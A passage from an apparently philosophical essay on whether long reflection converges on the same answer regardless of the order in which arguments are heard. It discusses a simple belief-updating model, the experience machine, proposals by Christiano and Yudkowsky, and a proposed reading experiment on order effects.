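Even with this rule, order matters again if people choose what to hear. Suppose people look only for arguments on the side they already favour, and each argument is as strong as the first. After nine arguments, someone who began with an argument in favour will be at +0.9 and someone who began with an argument against will be at −0.9. The two were 1 apart after the first argument and are now 1.8 apart, so the extra reflection has increased the effect of order.

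In the first version of the model, the last argument determines the answer, whereas in Ariely's experiments the first number had the most influence. Order can evidently affect people's answers in more than one way.

### What convergence would need

Reflection will lead people to the same answer regardless of where they began only if they eventually hear the same arguments and give each argument the same weight no matter when they hear it. A well-designed reading list could help with the first condition, and written notes might help with the second.

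They would also have to agree about what makes an argument good. In the model an argument always has the same force, but reflection can change what a person finds convincing. Someone who starts by reading defenders of the experience machine might come to see the desire for reality as sentimental, while someone who starts with its critics might come to see pleasure as trivial. By the time they exchange books, neither may be moved by what persuaded the other. Sobel and Rosati's objection to trying out lives in sequence applies here too, because the order in which a person reads the arguments shapes the person who compares them at the end.

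The proposals for very long reflection differ in how well they could detect whether reflection might have ended in a different answer. Christiano's simulation could restart from the same brain with the arguments in another order, and the AI system could adopt only the conclusions that every run reached. Yudkowsky's system would count endpoints of −0.25 and +0.25 as spread, so it should leave the question alone. A civilisation can go through its history only once, but separate communities within it could each reflect on the question and agree not to read one another's conclusions for a century.

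If the runs or communities disagreed, more reflection of the same kind would be unlikely to settle the question. Agreement might mean that they had found the answer people's values support, or that they shared a bias that reflection can't remove. For example, people who all dislike unfamiliar ways of life could refuse the experience machine no matter what order they considered the arguments in.

To test the effect of order, researchers could give two randomly chosen groups the same 12 essays about an unprecedented option, one a month in opposite orders. They could compare the groups' answers once both had read everything, and again after another year in which people read whatever they liked. A smaller gap the second time would suggest that ordinary reflection can undo the effect of what people read first, while a larger one would suggest that people were choosing their reading to fit the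 view they already had.
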